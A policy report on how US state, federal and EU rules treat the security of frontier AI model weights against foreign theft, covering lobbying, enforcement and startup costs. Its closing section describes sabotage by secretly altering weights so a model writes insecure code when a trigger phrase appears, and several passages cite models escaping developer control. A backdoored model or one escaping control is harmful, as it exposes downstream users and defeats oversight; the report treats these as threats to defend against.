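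The text supports the commenters. The post quotes an earlier version of the clause, which lacked the word "reasonable" but still required only appropriate protections. Suppose a developer keeps its weights on a few isolated machines, limits access to them, screens its staff and pays an outside team to attempt a break-in every year. A foreign intelligence service then bribes an employee of a chip supplier and copies the model. The developer could argue that its protections were reasonable, and if the court agreed, it would owe no fine under the clause. That argument would be much harder to make for a developer that had left the weights on researchers' laptops.

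The writer's premise also supports less than it seems to, because an intruder who gets into the network still has to get the weights out past any limit on outgoing data. If perfect security is impossible, that is a reason to require reasonable security, as the bill did, rather than none.

The writer made a better point in predicting that, after a breach, investigators would almost certainly blame the lab unless it could prove that its security vendor had been negligent. This overstates the legal burden, since in an ordinary civil case the Attorney General would have to prove that the developer had broken the law. But a judge who knows that a theft succeeded may find it hard to believe that the defences were good enough. In 2024 there was also no settled standard for protecting weights against a state, so a developer could not have known in advance what a court would accept. The bill would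 have required developers to consider guidance from NIST and other standards bodies, but this would have helped only once such guidance existed.

The complaint about suppliers is partly right, because every outside firm with access gives an attacker another way in. But the developer chooses its suppliers and decides what they can access. It could have the auditor work on its premises, on machines with no connection to the weights. If opening one email attachment can expose a frontier model, the developer has designed its network badly.

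The first commenter also doubted that vendors should carry more of the risk, because large AI companies can negotiate their own contracts and buy insurance, and an insurer would charge them more for using poor products. The writer answered that such contracts are often not negotiable, and that CrowdStrike, after its faulty update in 2024, had relied on terms limiting its liability to twice a customer's annual bill. The commenter replied that a security vendor would be a terrible insurer, because one flaw in its product could hit all its customers at once and their claims would bankrupt it. This is a problem with shifting the loss to vendors, but it does not show that the AI company should bear all of it.

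### What the opposition letters objected to

The letter from Andreessen Horowitz (2024) comes closer to attacking the clause than any other letter from industry. The venture capital firm, which manages investments in nearly 100 AI companies, wrote to Wiener on August 2. The firm complains of a "plethora" of complex duties that are expensive to meet, especially for startups, and lists "administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" first. It leaves out the clause's words about advanced persistent threats. The firm objects to the cost of the duty and does not claim that foreign spies are weak, uninterested or impossible to stop.

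In its letter, Andreessen Horowitz warns that Chinese companies are rapidly catching up with the best American models, and that the bill could drive developers abroad, including to China, which it says may exploit AI to undermine American security. The firm is worried about lost competitiveness and does not discuss theft. Despite its worry about China, it lists the protection of models only as a burden. It may have believed that the largest developers would protect their weights without a law, but it does not make that argument in the letter.

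Andreessen Horowitz also argued that parts of the bill were themselves security risks. It said hackers could exploit a built-in shutdown mechanism, much as they exploit deliberate weaknesses in encryption, and that competitors or "bad actors" could obtain secret technical information from audit reports by filing a public records request. The final bill addressed the second concern by exempting the safety protocols and audit reports from disclosure under the state's public records law.

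The firm's argument that existing law makes the bill unnecessary is weak when applied to theft by states. The firm points out that large cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction are already crimes. The threat of prosecution may deter an employee or a local criminal, but it does little to deter an intelligence officer working from his own country under the protection of the government that ordered the theft.

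The other opponents focused on different provisions. Engine (2024), a non-profit that represents startups in policy debates, wrote that a developer cannot certify a model as safe before training it, because there is nothing to test yet. It also considered the thresholds arbitrary and expected the liability rules to discourage open-source models, on which many startups depend. Engine did not mention cybersecurity duties.

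Two groups wrote mainly to defend open-weight models. The AI Alliance, a coalition whose members include Meta and IBM, objected in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that a developer cannot shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded. It added that open-source software has historically been more secure because outsiders can examine it and report flaws. That argument about finding flaws has no bearing on whether a spy can steal a secret model. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) asked Wiener for a clearer definition of "reasonable assurance", the standard the bill then used for safety. They compared an AI developer to the maker of a word processor, who cannot guarantee that nobody will use the program to write a ransom note.

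In a passage quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress accuses the bill of forcing developers to write "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". The committee replied that leading AI researchers and company executives had publicly warned of such dangers. The quotation is about AI systems that escape human control, not foreign intelligence services, so it is not evidence that the industry denied the risk from states. On its campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the group objects to vague requirements, the threat of prosecution for perjury and possible limits on free speech.

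The California Chamber of Commerce wrote on behalf of a coalition of trade associations. The passages that the two legislative committees quote concern vague and impractical duties, liability for what users do with a model, and conflicts with federal policy. The coalition also proposed waiting until the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, had finished its work before considering "safety and security protocols" based on the institute's standards. This was the closest the coalition came to addressing security, and it discussed only timing, without saying who the attacker might be.

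| Opponent | Mentions the security clause? | Disputes the threat from states? | Main objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Yes, as an expensive duty | No | Effect on startups, liability, vagueness, shutdown duty |
| Engine | No | No | Safety decision before training, liability, thresholds |
| AI Alliance | No | No | Shutdown duty, unworkable exemption, harm to open-source models |
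| Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face | No | No | Vagueness, burden on developers, thresholds |
| Chamber of Progress, campaign page and quoted passages | No | No, but calls dangers from AI itself imaginary | Vagueness, perjury, free speech |
| California Chamber of Commerce coalition, quoted passages | No | No | Vagueness, liability, shutdown duty, conflict with federal policy |

Only one of the six opponents mentions the security clause, and none disputes that states might try to steal model weights. The count leaves out letters from OpenAI, Meta, Google and the startup investor Y Combinator, and Anthropic's letters requesting amendments. It therefore represents investors, trade groups and open-source organisations much better than it does the frontier developers, which had the most valuable weights to protect.

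Many of the bill's opponents had no model weights to protect. By June, 19 organisations had registered opposition with the Assembly committee, and two more opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. None was a frontier developer acting in its own name. Some were technology associations that represent large AI companies, but the list also includes associations of advertisers, land title companies and fuel retailers. The cost of keeping out foreign spies cannot explain why groups like the land title association opposed the bill.

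### What the silence can show

None of these six opponents played down foreign spies, which is fairly good evidence that the tactic was not widespread in the campaign against SB 1047, but hardly any evidence against occasional use. If each opponent had a 40 percent chance of using it, independently of the others, the chance that none did would be less than 5 percent. If each had a 10 percent chance, it would be 53 percent. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest because lobbying groups borrow one another's arguments and are not really independent.

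A comparison with the nuclear industry supports the same conclusion. The Nuclear Energy Institute disputed in detail the weapons that attackers were assumed to have, whereas the opponents of SB 1047 wrote nothing similar about the skill or intentions of foreign hackers. But the nuclear regulator had specified those weapons, which gave the industry something definite to dispute, while California's clause named a broad class of attackers and left the details for later.

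The bill's supporters said little about nation-state attackers either. Encode Justice, one of its sponsors, described the clause as a way to "block hackers and prevent misuse". The Assembly committee's summary of the clause mentions unauthorised access and misuse but not advanced persistent threats. A lobbyist who relied on such summaries might not have noticed that the clause covered foreign intelligence services. The opponents' silence on the point therefore reveals little about what they privately believed.

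Opponents that did not mention the clause did not necessarily accept it. The clause required protection against "unsafe post-training modifications", but a developer that publishes its weights cannot stop others from modifying them. A court might have limited this duty to copies under the developer's control, but the wording was ambiguous enough to worry an open-source organisation. The AI Alliance and the Mozilla group raised similar problems with other parts of the bill, but either overlooked this one or considered it minor. A letter has room for only a few complaints, and an order to shut down a model or a charge of perjury is easier to explain to a legislator than a phrase about cybersecurity.

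The largest developers had a further reason to avoid the subject. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had promised the White House that they would invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect unreleased model weights. A company that publicly called such protection pointless in 2024 would have had to explain its earlier promise. The Senate Judiciary Committee used the promise to argue that the bill would require little beyond what the companies had already accepted. That argument was partly right, but the commitments the committee quoted did not mention state attackers and carried no fines.

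Developers could also have waited until the bill became law to argue over how much security the clause demanded. It required only protections that were reasonable and appropriate to the risk, so the dispute would have come when a company had to justify its defences to an auditor or a judge. A low estimate of the threat from foreign attackers could then have saved the company a great deal of money. The governor vetoed the bill before any developer had to put such an estimate in writing.

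## What happened to the security clause in later laws and bills?

SB 1047 would have required developers to protect their models against skilled and well-funded attackers. Since it failed, legislators in California, New York and Washington have continued to address the security of model weights, but their laws and bills instead require developers to publish a description of their own security and then follow it. The versions that became law or reached Congress no longer mention skilled attackers, so a company can leave foreign intelligence services out of its plans without having to argue about them.

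### California's SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on regulating frontier models. Senator Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on their report and became law on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto. It places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

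*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, requires certain developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer keeps "internal or external parties" from altering or transferring unreleased weights without permission. "External parties" includes both amateur hackers and foreign intelligence services, and the clause doesn't specify which of them the developer has to stop.

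SB 53 also requires the developer to "implement" and "comply with" its framework, which gives the clause some legal force but gives developers a reason to promise less. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model from a company whose framework says its defences will withstand such services, the company may have broken its framework and could owe a fine of up to $1 million. A company that promised only to keep out criminals may still have complied with its framework after the same kind of theft.

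Anthropic withdrew its promise of protection against states five months after SB 53 became law, but the timing is weak evidence that the law's incentive influenced the decision. Karnofsky had begun arguing for the change in February 2025, well before the law passed, and he gives other reasons for it.

The law makes it harder for a developer to weaken a commitment unnoticed. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It may remove details from the published text to protect its cybersecurity, but it must explain the removal as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

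SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" covers only part of what a government fears from espionage. It is the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, because a model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime largely by itself, or escaped control. A foreign laboratory that used stolen weights to catch up with American research would cause none of these harms directly, so a developer could manage every risk in the definition and still leave its country's technological lead exposed.

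### What industry asked for in SB 53

Opposition to SB 53 led legislators to narrow its requirement to report the theft of model weights. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on September 11, lists several ways legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". One was to limit certain reportable incidents to those that actually cause harm. Under the enacted text, a developer must report the theft of its weights, or unauthorised access to them, only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

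If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and kept quiet about it, the theft would hurt nobody at first, so this provision would not require the developer to report it. California would then learn less about how often nation-states steal weights, which is disputed. The committee's analysis links the narrowing to opposition in general, but does not name the group that asked for it or show that anyone wanted to hide espionage. A company might simply have objected to reporting every minor breach.

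Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Both changes weakened enforcement of what companies say about security, although neither applied only to security.

Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, still wanted amendments. In a letter that the committee quotes, they argued for less disclosure on security grounds. They warned that "cybercriminals, foreign adversaries, or bad actors" might obtain the risk summaries that developers would send to the state's emergency office, and that without very strong safeguards the transparency rules could make people less safe. They also thought developers should be able to withhold sensitive security information without justifying each removal.

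Rather than playing down the threat from foreign spies, the trade groups used it to argue against a duty. They treated foreign adversaries as capable of stealing documents from a government office. They didn't conclude that developers also need strong defences, but they had little reason to in comments on a disclosure bill. Their point about documents is sound, because a detailed public account of a company's defences could help someone attack it.

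The requests had little visible effect on the final text. The enacted law still requires developers to justify removals and to send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use. It exempts the summaries from public records requests and limits access to officials who need them, but the version before the committee already contained those protections.

Anthropic supported SB 53. In its letter, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates", and wrote that the bill would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did. It did not specify the mandates, so the remark is not evidence that it had objected to SB 1047's security clause. Anthropic also argued that, without a law, competition could lead companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Requiring companies to do what Anthropic already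 did would cost it little and stop its rivals from doing less.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act began closer to SB 1047. An earlier print from the New York State Senate required large developers to describe "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" for frontier models under their control. These protections had to appropriately reduce the risk of unauthorised access or misuse leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

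That clause would have required a developer to describe reasonable protections in a written protocol, so an accurate description of weak ones would not have been enough. The developer would also have had to put the protocol into effect before using or releasing the model and hire an outside auditor every year. If a theft of weights gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, the developer would have had to report it within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt. The state's Attorney General could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

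New York's legislature passed the act in June 2025. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a text nearly identical to SB 53, and legislators then won back some stronger provisions. She signed the act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) records that the amendment became law on March 27, 2026.

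As summarised in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amended security clause follows California's wording. It refers to unreleased weights and to "internal or external parties", and no longer includes the phrase about sophisticated actors. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Two accounts suggest that companies influenced the New York and California laws as a whole, but neither shows anyone asking for a weaker security clause. The New York act's sponsor, state senator Andrew Gounardes, complained of "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms" in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Route Fifty reports that California had made significant changes to SB 53 at the request of powerful AI developers. Hochul replaced almost the entire New York text with California's,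 which is enough to explain why that phrase disappeared, so its removal could be a side effect of a much larger negotiation.

New York's law is still somewhat stronger than California's in other ways. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but omits outside audits and lowers the fines. According to the New York State Senate announcement, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by developer fees, will enforce the law and issue rules. An office with its own staff could ask developers what they mean by "external parties", even if the act sets no minimum standard.

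### The federal bills of 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) published a draft federal bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". It omits California's reference to internal and external parties, so it doesn't describe the attacker.

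In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's main provisions on frontier models as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Its security clause is identical to the draft's. The US Attorney General or the attorney general of a participating state could sue over a violation for up to $1 million a day, or $365 million for a full year. That is far more than one fine under SB 53, but still small compared with the cost of full-scale SL5 facilities.

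Both federal texts treat any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a reportable incident, even if no one is harmed. The FRONTIER Act gives developers 72 hours to report it. Over several years, such reports could show whether foreign services are trying to steal weights, though they would cover only the incidents that developers notice.

Cybersecurity Dive reported that the June draft would also have the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit the security measures that protect weights. The GAO, which investigated the nuclear regulator's threat model, would not have to pay for those measures. The sponsors left the audit out of the FRONTIER Act. In the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the only study assigned to the GAO concerns the market for outside assessors. The sponsors also dropped the draft's chapters on the workforce and research, so the omission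 is not evidence that anyone objected to the audit.

Two trade associations, the Information Technology Industry Council and BSA, welcomed a different security measure in the draft, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It would renew a law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks with the government and one another without fear of liability or antitrust suits. The industry's support is unsurprising, since the measure would lower a company's legal risk without requiring it to build anything. That support does not show what the two associations thought of the clause on weights.

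### Where a federal security level could come from

The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official set a security level, though the bill does not set one itself. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue "minimum requirements" for developers' frameworks, covering each subject in the bill's list, including the security of weights. The Under Secretary could in principle require developers to plan for state attackers, or to reach something like RAND's SL4.

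It is unclear whether the bill permits such a demanding rule. Rep. Trahan's office describes the rulemaking authority as narrow, and a minimum requirement for a framework could concern only what the document has to discuss. A cautious official might require every developer to name the attackers it expects, which would take a few pages of writing. A more ambitious official might list the attackers that every developer has to stop, which could require a company to build a new data centre.

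The Under Secretary would have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments. Companies would then have a specific standard to dispute, as the nuclear industry did in 2003 when its regulator proposed that plants defend against a stronger attacker. Companies have more to gain from arguing at that stage, so the lack of a fight over spies while Congress considers the bill would be poor evidence that they accept a state-level standard.

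The bill also requires outside assessment of "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A licensed assessor would judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. The bill defines safeguards as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the assessor must consider both the probability and the size of a catastrophe. Catastrophic risk includes risks from how a developer stores a model, so harm that begins with a theft could count.

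The outcome of such a test can depend on the estimate of the attacker. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's expected benefits are worth $10 billion and that a foreign service with the weights would have a one-in-ten chance of causing $1 trillion in damage.

| Chance that a foreign service steals the weights | Expected damage | Do the benefits outweigh the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2 billion | Yes |
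| 20% | $20 billion | No |

A developer could keep selling the same model, with the same benefits and no better defences, if it persuades its assessor that foreign spies are unlikely to succeed. A test based on costs and benefits is sensible in itself, but it gives the company a reason to argue that the threat is low. An assessor without access to secret intelligence would have trouble checking that claim, and the bill's safeguards on assessors' independence from the industry would not solve that problem.

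The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from adding their own duties on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office says this is aimed at closely related state laws and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A direct duty to protect weights, like the one in SB 1047, does not clearly fall under any of the three areas. Going by the summary's wording, a state might still be able to impose one, though a developer would surely challenge it in court.

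### The European code of practice

The European Union came closer than any American legislature to naming a security level. Its AI Act requires companies providing the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for those models and their physical infrastructure. Experts drafted a voluntary code of practice between late 2024 and July 2025 to help companies comply.

The third draft of the code, from March 2025, set RAND's SL3 or an equivalent as the minimum security level for companies. This minimum covered threats from insiders and well-resourced non-state outsiders, but not from states. The draft mentioned SL4 and SL5 as possible higher goals.

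The final code requires each company to set its own security goal and name the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. The code is weaker than the draft in that a company no longer has to reach a particular RAND level, but stronger in that a company that expects attacks from foreign intelligence services must include them in its goal.

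That last condition gives a company a direct reason to dispute the threat. Suppose two developers with equally valuable models sign the code. One has to plan a defence because it writes that it expects a foreign intelligence service to try to steal its weights, while the other avoids that expense by writing that it expects only criminals and disloyal employees. The European Commission can question the second company's judgement, but the public may see only a summary of the document that contains it.

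The reason SL3 was removed is not clear from the drafts. Companies may have wanted a more flexible standard, or the drafters may not have wanted to base a law on a research organisation's scale. RAND itself had said that its levels should not be used as requirements.

| Text | Attackers it names | Protection it requires | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Advanced persistent threats and other sophisticated actors | Reasonable and appropriate to the risk | California's Attorney General |
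| SB 53 (2025, law) | Internal or external parties | What the developer describes | California's Attorney General |
| RAISE Act, earlier print (2025) | Sophisticated actors | Reasonable protections that appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm | New York's Attorney General |
| RAISE Act, amended (2026, law) | Internal or external parties | What the developer describes | New office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
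| Great American AI Act (June 2026, draft) | None | What the developer describes, with an outside check on whether it is adequate | US and participating state attorneys general |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026, bill) | None | What the developer describes, subject to federal minimum requirements, with an outside check for the largest | US and participating state attorneys general |
| EU code, third draft (March 2025) | Well-resourced non-state outsiders, and insiders | At least RAND SL3 or equivalent | European Commission, through the AI Act |
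| EU code, final (July 2025) | Non-state outsiders, insiders, and others the company expects | The company's own security goal | European Commission, through the AI Act |

### The export rule of January 2025

The US government has also tried to protect weights through export controls. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, the weights of the most powerful closed models. It also set security conditions for some of the foreign data centres that would hold them.

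Nvidia attacked the rule as a threat to American competitiveness, but because the company sells chips, its objection is weak evidence of how AI developers viewed the danger to their weights. In May 2025, shortly before companies would have had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it, saying the rule would stifle innovation and burden companies with new requirements. A government can therefore drop a security requirement because it burdens companies, without claiming that foreign spies pose no threat.

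### Punishing the thief

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, in April 2026. The bill takes foreign theft very seriously but would cost American developers almost nothing. It names China and Russia as countries of concern, calls unauthorised acquisition of American models a threat to national security, and says that the government should "identify, punish, and deter" those responsible.

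Despite the bill's title, the attack it defines is mainly distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In a "model extraction attack", someone extracts a closed model's abilities by querying it through false accounts, while bypassing access controls, or in breach of the owner's terms. Investigators may infer this purpose from signs such as the volume of queries and the coordinated use of many accounts. If a spy bribed an engineer to copy the weights, the theft would not clearly fit this definition, because it would not require querying the model.

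Under H.R. 8283, the State Department would identify the foreign companies responsible for attacks on American companies' AI models, count as far as possible the attempted attacks over the previous two years, and find out whether foreign governments had helped. The Commerce Department would consult the models' owners, who could choose whether to take part, and develop advice on defending against attacks. The first report would be due after 210 days, with annual updates for three years.

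The public could learn more from these reports about what foreign companies and governments are doing. But support for a bill like this is weak evidence of a developer's candour, because the developer would gain protection for its business while the government did most of the work. A company could warn Congress about Chinese theft in support of H.R. 8283 and still resist a duty to secure its own weights. It could describe the attacker the same way in both cases and object only to paying for the security itself.

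Punishment is also less useful against an intelligence service than against a company. The US government can cut a foreign AI company off from American technology or customers, and the company may decide that distillation isn't worth the risk. When a spy agency secretly copies weights, the victim has to discover the theft and identify the thief before the government can impose sanctions, so the agency may never face them, and sanctions cannot recover the weights in any case.

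### Anthropic's own proposal

In October 2026, Anthropic offered Congress its own AI safety bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* carries a Reuters account of a Politico report, which cited three people with knowledge of the effort. The bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed an imminent risk of causing over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

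Anthropic's spokesperson told Reuters that the bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and get independent evaluations. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws, including California's.

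The news report says the bill covers safety and security, but it mentions no duty to protect weights against theft. A summary of an unpublished draft could easily have left out a clause about cybersecurity, so the omission is weak evidence that the bill lacks one. In February, Anthropic had recommended that the whole industry reach roughly RAND SL4 for the most dangerous models. If the bill contains no such duty, the company has passed up an obvious chance to turn its recommendation into law. A federal duty would also remove Anthropic's objection that it cannot bear the cost of such protection alone while its competitors spend less.

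Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other frontier labs had gone, but he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He compared the bills as a whole, not their treatment of foreign spies.

By mid-October 2026, Congress had not passed any federal AI law, according to CNA, and was out of session until after the November elections. H.R. 8283 and the FRONTIER Act will lapse if they do not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

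## What do startups and open-source developers stand to lose?

Most of the security duties that legislatures have passed or considered since 2024 don't apply to small companies, although opponents of frontier-model bills often warn that small companies would bear the cost. A startup's possible losses depend more on how fast it grows and on whether larger developers keep publishing models it can build on.

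### Why fixed costs weigh more on a small company

Some security costs are the same for small and large companies. The draft SL5 standard's rule that two people must always be present requires at least 8.4 full-time employees per room. That is 21 percent of the staff at a company with 40 employees and 0.2 percent at one with 4,000. A shielded room and a yearly break-in test by an elite team aren't much cheaper for a small company either.

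Other costs grow with the company. A startup with 15 researchers, for example, would not have to revoke hundreds of people's access to the weights, and it has fewer copies to track. If it rents processors from a cloud company with a secure enough site, it can share the cost of guards and walls with other tenants.

A contract can also bind a small company to these requirements, because RAND's SL3 extends to a developer's suppliers. A startup that sells testing software to a frontier developer might have to comply to keep that customer, even if the law exempts it.

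### Which companies the FRONTIER Act would cover

The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 U.S. House bill, includes its security clause in the framework that a "large frontier developer" must publish and follow. To qualify, a developer must have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates must also have taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

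A hypothetical startup with $20 million in yearly revenue would take in $60 million over three years, enough to pass the revenue test. It would still have no framework duty unless it had also spent $1 billion on AI. If it had trained a model above the computing threshold, it would have to publish a report on each new model and report any theft of its weights. These duties take staff time but don't require a new building.

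Now suppose the startup grows quickly and its security bill is $30 million a year. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 20 | 60 | 150 | 300 |
| AI spending | 80 | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| AI spending over the past 36 months | 80 | 280 | 680 | 1,200 |
| Security bill as a share of the year's AI spending | 38% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
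| Framework duty? | No | No | No | Yes, late in the year |

If the company spends evenly through each year, it passes $1 billion in August of the fourth year. The bill measures the totals on the first day of each month, so the company counts as large from September 1. Once the law has been in force for a year, a company in this position has 90 days to publish a framework, register and hire an auditor.

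A bill of $30 million would be manageable by then. But if the Commerce Department set a standard that cost $300 million a year to meet, the company would spend half as much on security as on all its AI work that year. A competitor with an AI budget of $20 billion would spend 1.5 percent of that budget to meet the same standard. So the complaint about fixed costs is much more justified for a developer that has just crossed the threshold than for a startup with $20 million in revenue.

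Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says the bill covers only a "handful of companies" and not startups (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That fairly describes the framework duty, but the reporting duties have no revenue or spending test.

Spending on security counts towards the $1 billion threshold, so a developer that has spent $985 million on research would reach it by spending $15 million on security. This gives the developer a slight reason to delay security spending, though its research would soon take it over the threshold anyway. The revenue test creates a bigger problem because it can exempt a laboratory whose model a foreign intelligence service would want. A well-funded laboratory with no product could spend $3 billion in three years and train a leading model, yet not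 be required to have a framework because it had earned less than $50 million.

The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the framework duty to smaller companies. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Rep. Trahan published an outline of a revised bill on November 19, but the full text had not appeared ten days later. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that the revisions would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. A company just above the threshold would then have less freedom to choose cheap defences.

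### What startup groups say

The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, objected in 2026 to Illinois's SB 315, which adds a yearly outside audit to rules like California's. Jeremy Kudon, the network's executive director, called the audit an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers, according to Shaw Local. He said they would have to spend scarce capital on lawyers and lobbyists. His objection did not concern state attackers.

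The audit does not apply to the companies he described. Illinois passed the bill into law, but only developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year need an audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Akerman, another law firm, estimates that the law covers perhaps a dozen companies. A startup with $20 million in annual revenue would take more than four years to reach $500 million, even if its revenue doubled every year. A hypothetical $2 million audit would take 10 percent of the startup's revenue today but 0.4 percent once its revenue reached the threshold.

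Kudon replied that $500 million is "not that much money" in a fast-growing industry, and that companies that adapt large open-source models tend to fall under the definition of a frontier developer. He may be right about the definition. The FRONTIER Act, for example, counts the computing used to train the original model as well as any later fine-tuning, so on a broad reading a startup that fine-tuned a very large open model would be a frontier developer. But it would face an audit in Illinois or a framework duty under the federal bill only if it also met the financial tests.

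Other critics said the audits were premature because nobody yet certifies AI auditors. According to NPR Illinois' *AI security debate emerges as “one of the most important issues”*, one opponent complained that the Illinois bill "requires companies to hire auditors who don't exist". In reply, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* points out that audits begin only in 2028 and check whether a developer follows its own framework. An auditor would therefore check whether the company had taken the security measures it promised, without judging whether those measures would stop a spy.

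NetChoice, a technology trade association, argued that investors would value a frontier AI company in Illinois less because they couldn't predict what compliance would cost. This could affect a startup years before it has any compliance costs, since investors pay for what they expect it to become. The effect on a typical startup should be small. If one in fifty ever reached the threshold and then paid $30 million a year, the average would be $600,000 a year per startup, and most of that would be far in the future.

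Rules that differ between states may hurt small companies more than large ones. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association made this argument in December. He said some services might withdraw from states where compliance was too difficult. One of his examples was online safety law, where some states require age checks but restrict the personal data companies could use to do them. The argument is weaker for laws on frontier models, which exempt most small companies from their main duties.

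A lower computing threshold could bring many more startups under a security duty. The bill Anthropic drafted in October 2026 defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's figure. The venture capitalist David Sacks complained that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 10^25 cost $10 million, which a well-funded startup can afford.

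The threshold matters for security because the draft would require frontier developers to "maintain a robust security program", according to a company spokesperson cited in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. The account CNA carried did not include this detail. Adding a revenue or spending test to the computing threshold would largely answer Sacks's objection.

*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the newsletter amuse on X, warns of a different obstacle, a shortage of licensed assessors. It acknowledges that the FRONTIER Act requires an assessor only for "very large" developers. Still, a company approaching that size could find that its established competitors have already hired the few qualified firms.

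### Before, after and instead of an open release

Open-weight developers eventually publish the model weights that other developers have to guard, but they keep them secret during training and testing, when a spy could steal them. If a developer plans to publish in two months, the thief gets the weights at most two months early, and perhaps also some early versions without safeguards that the developer never meant to release. That is worth much less than a model that would have stayed secret for years, so very expensive protection is hard to justify.

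Sabotage is a more serious danger before release. A spy could secretly alter the weights, for instance to make the model write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, and this would affect everyone who later downloaded the model. The FRONTIER Act's security clause covers unauthorised modification as well as transfer. To prevent sabotage, a developer has to control who can change the weights, which may be easier than stopping every attempt to copy them.

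Once the developer has published the weights, theft no longer matters, since a foreign intelligence service can download them like anyone else. The developer can still publish a digital fingerprint of the file so that users can check that nobody has altered their copy.

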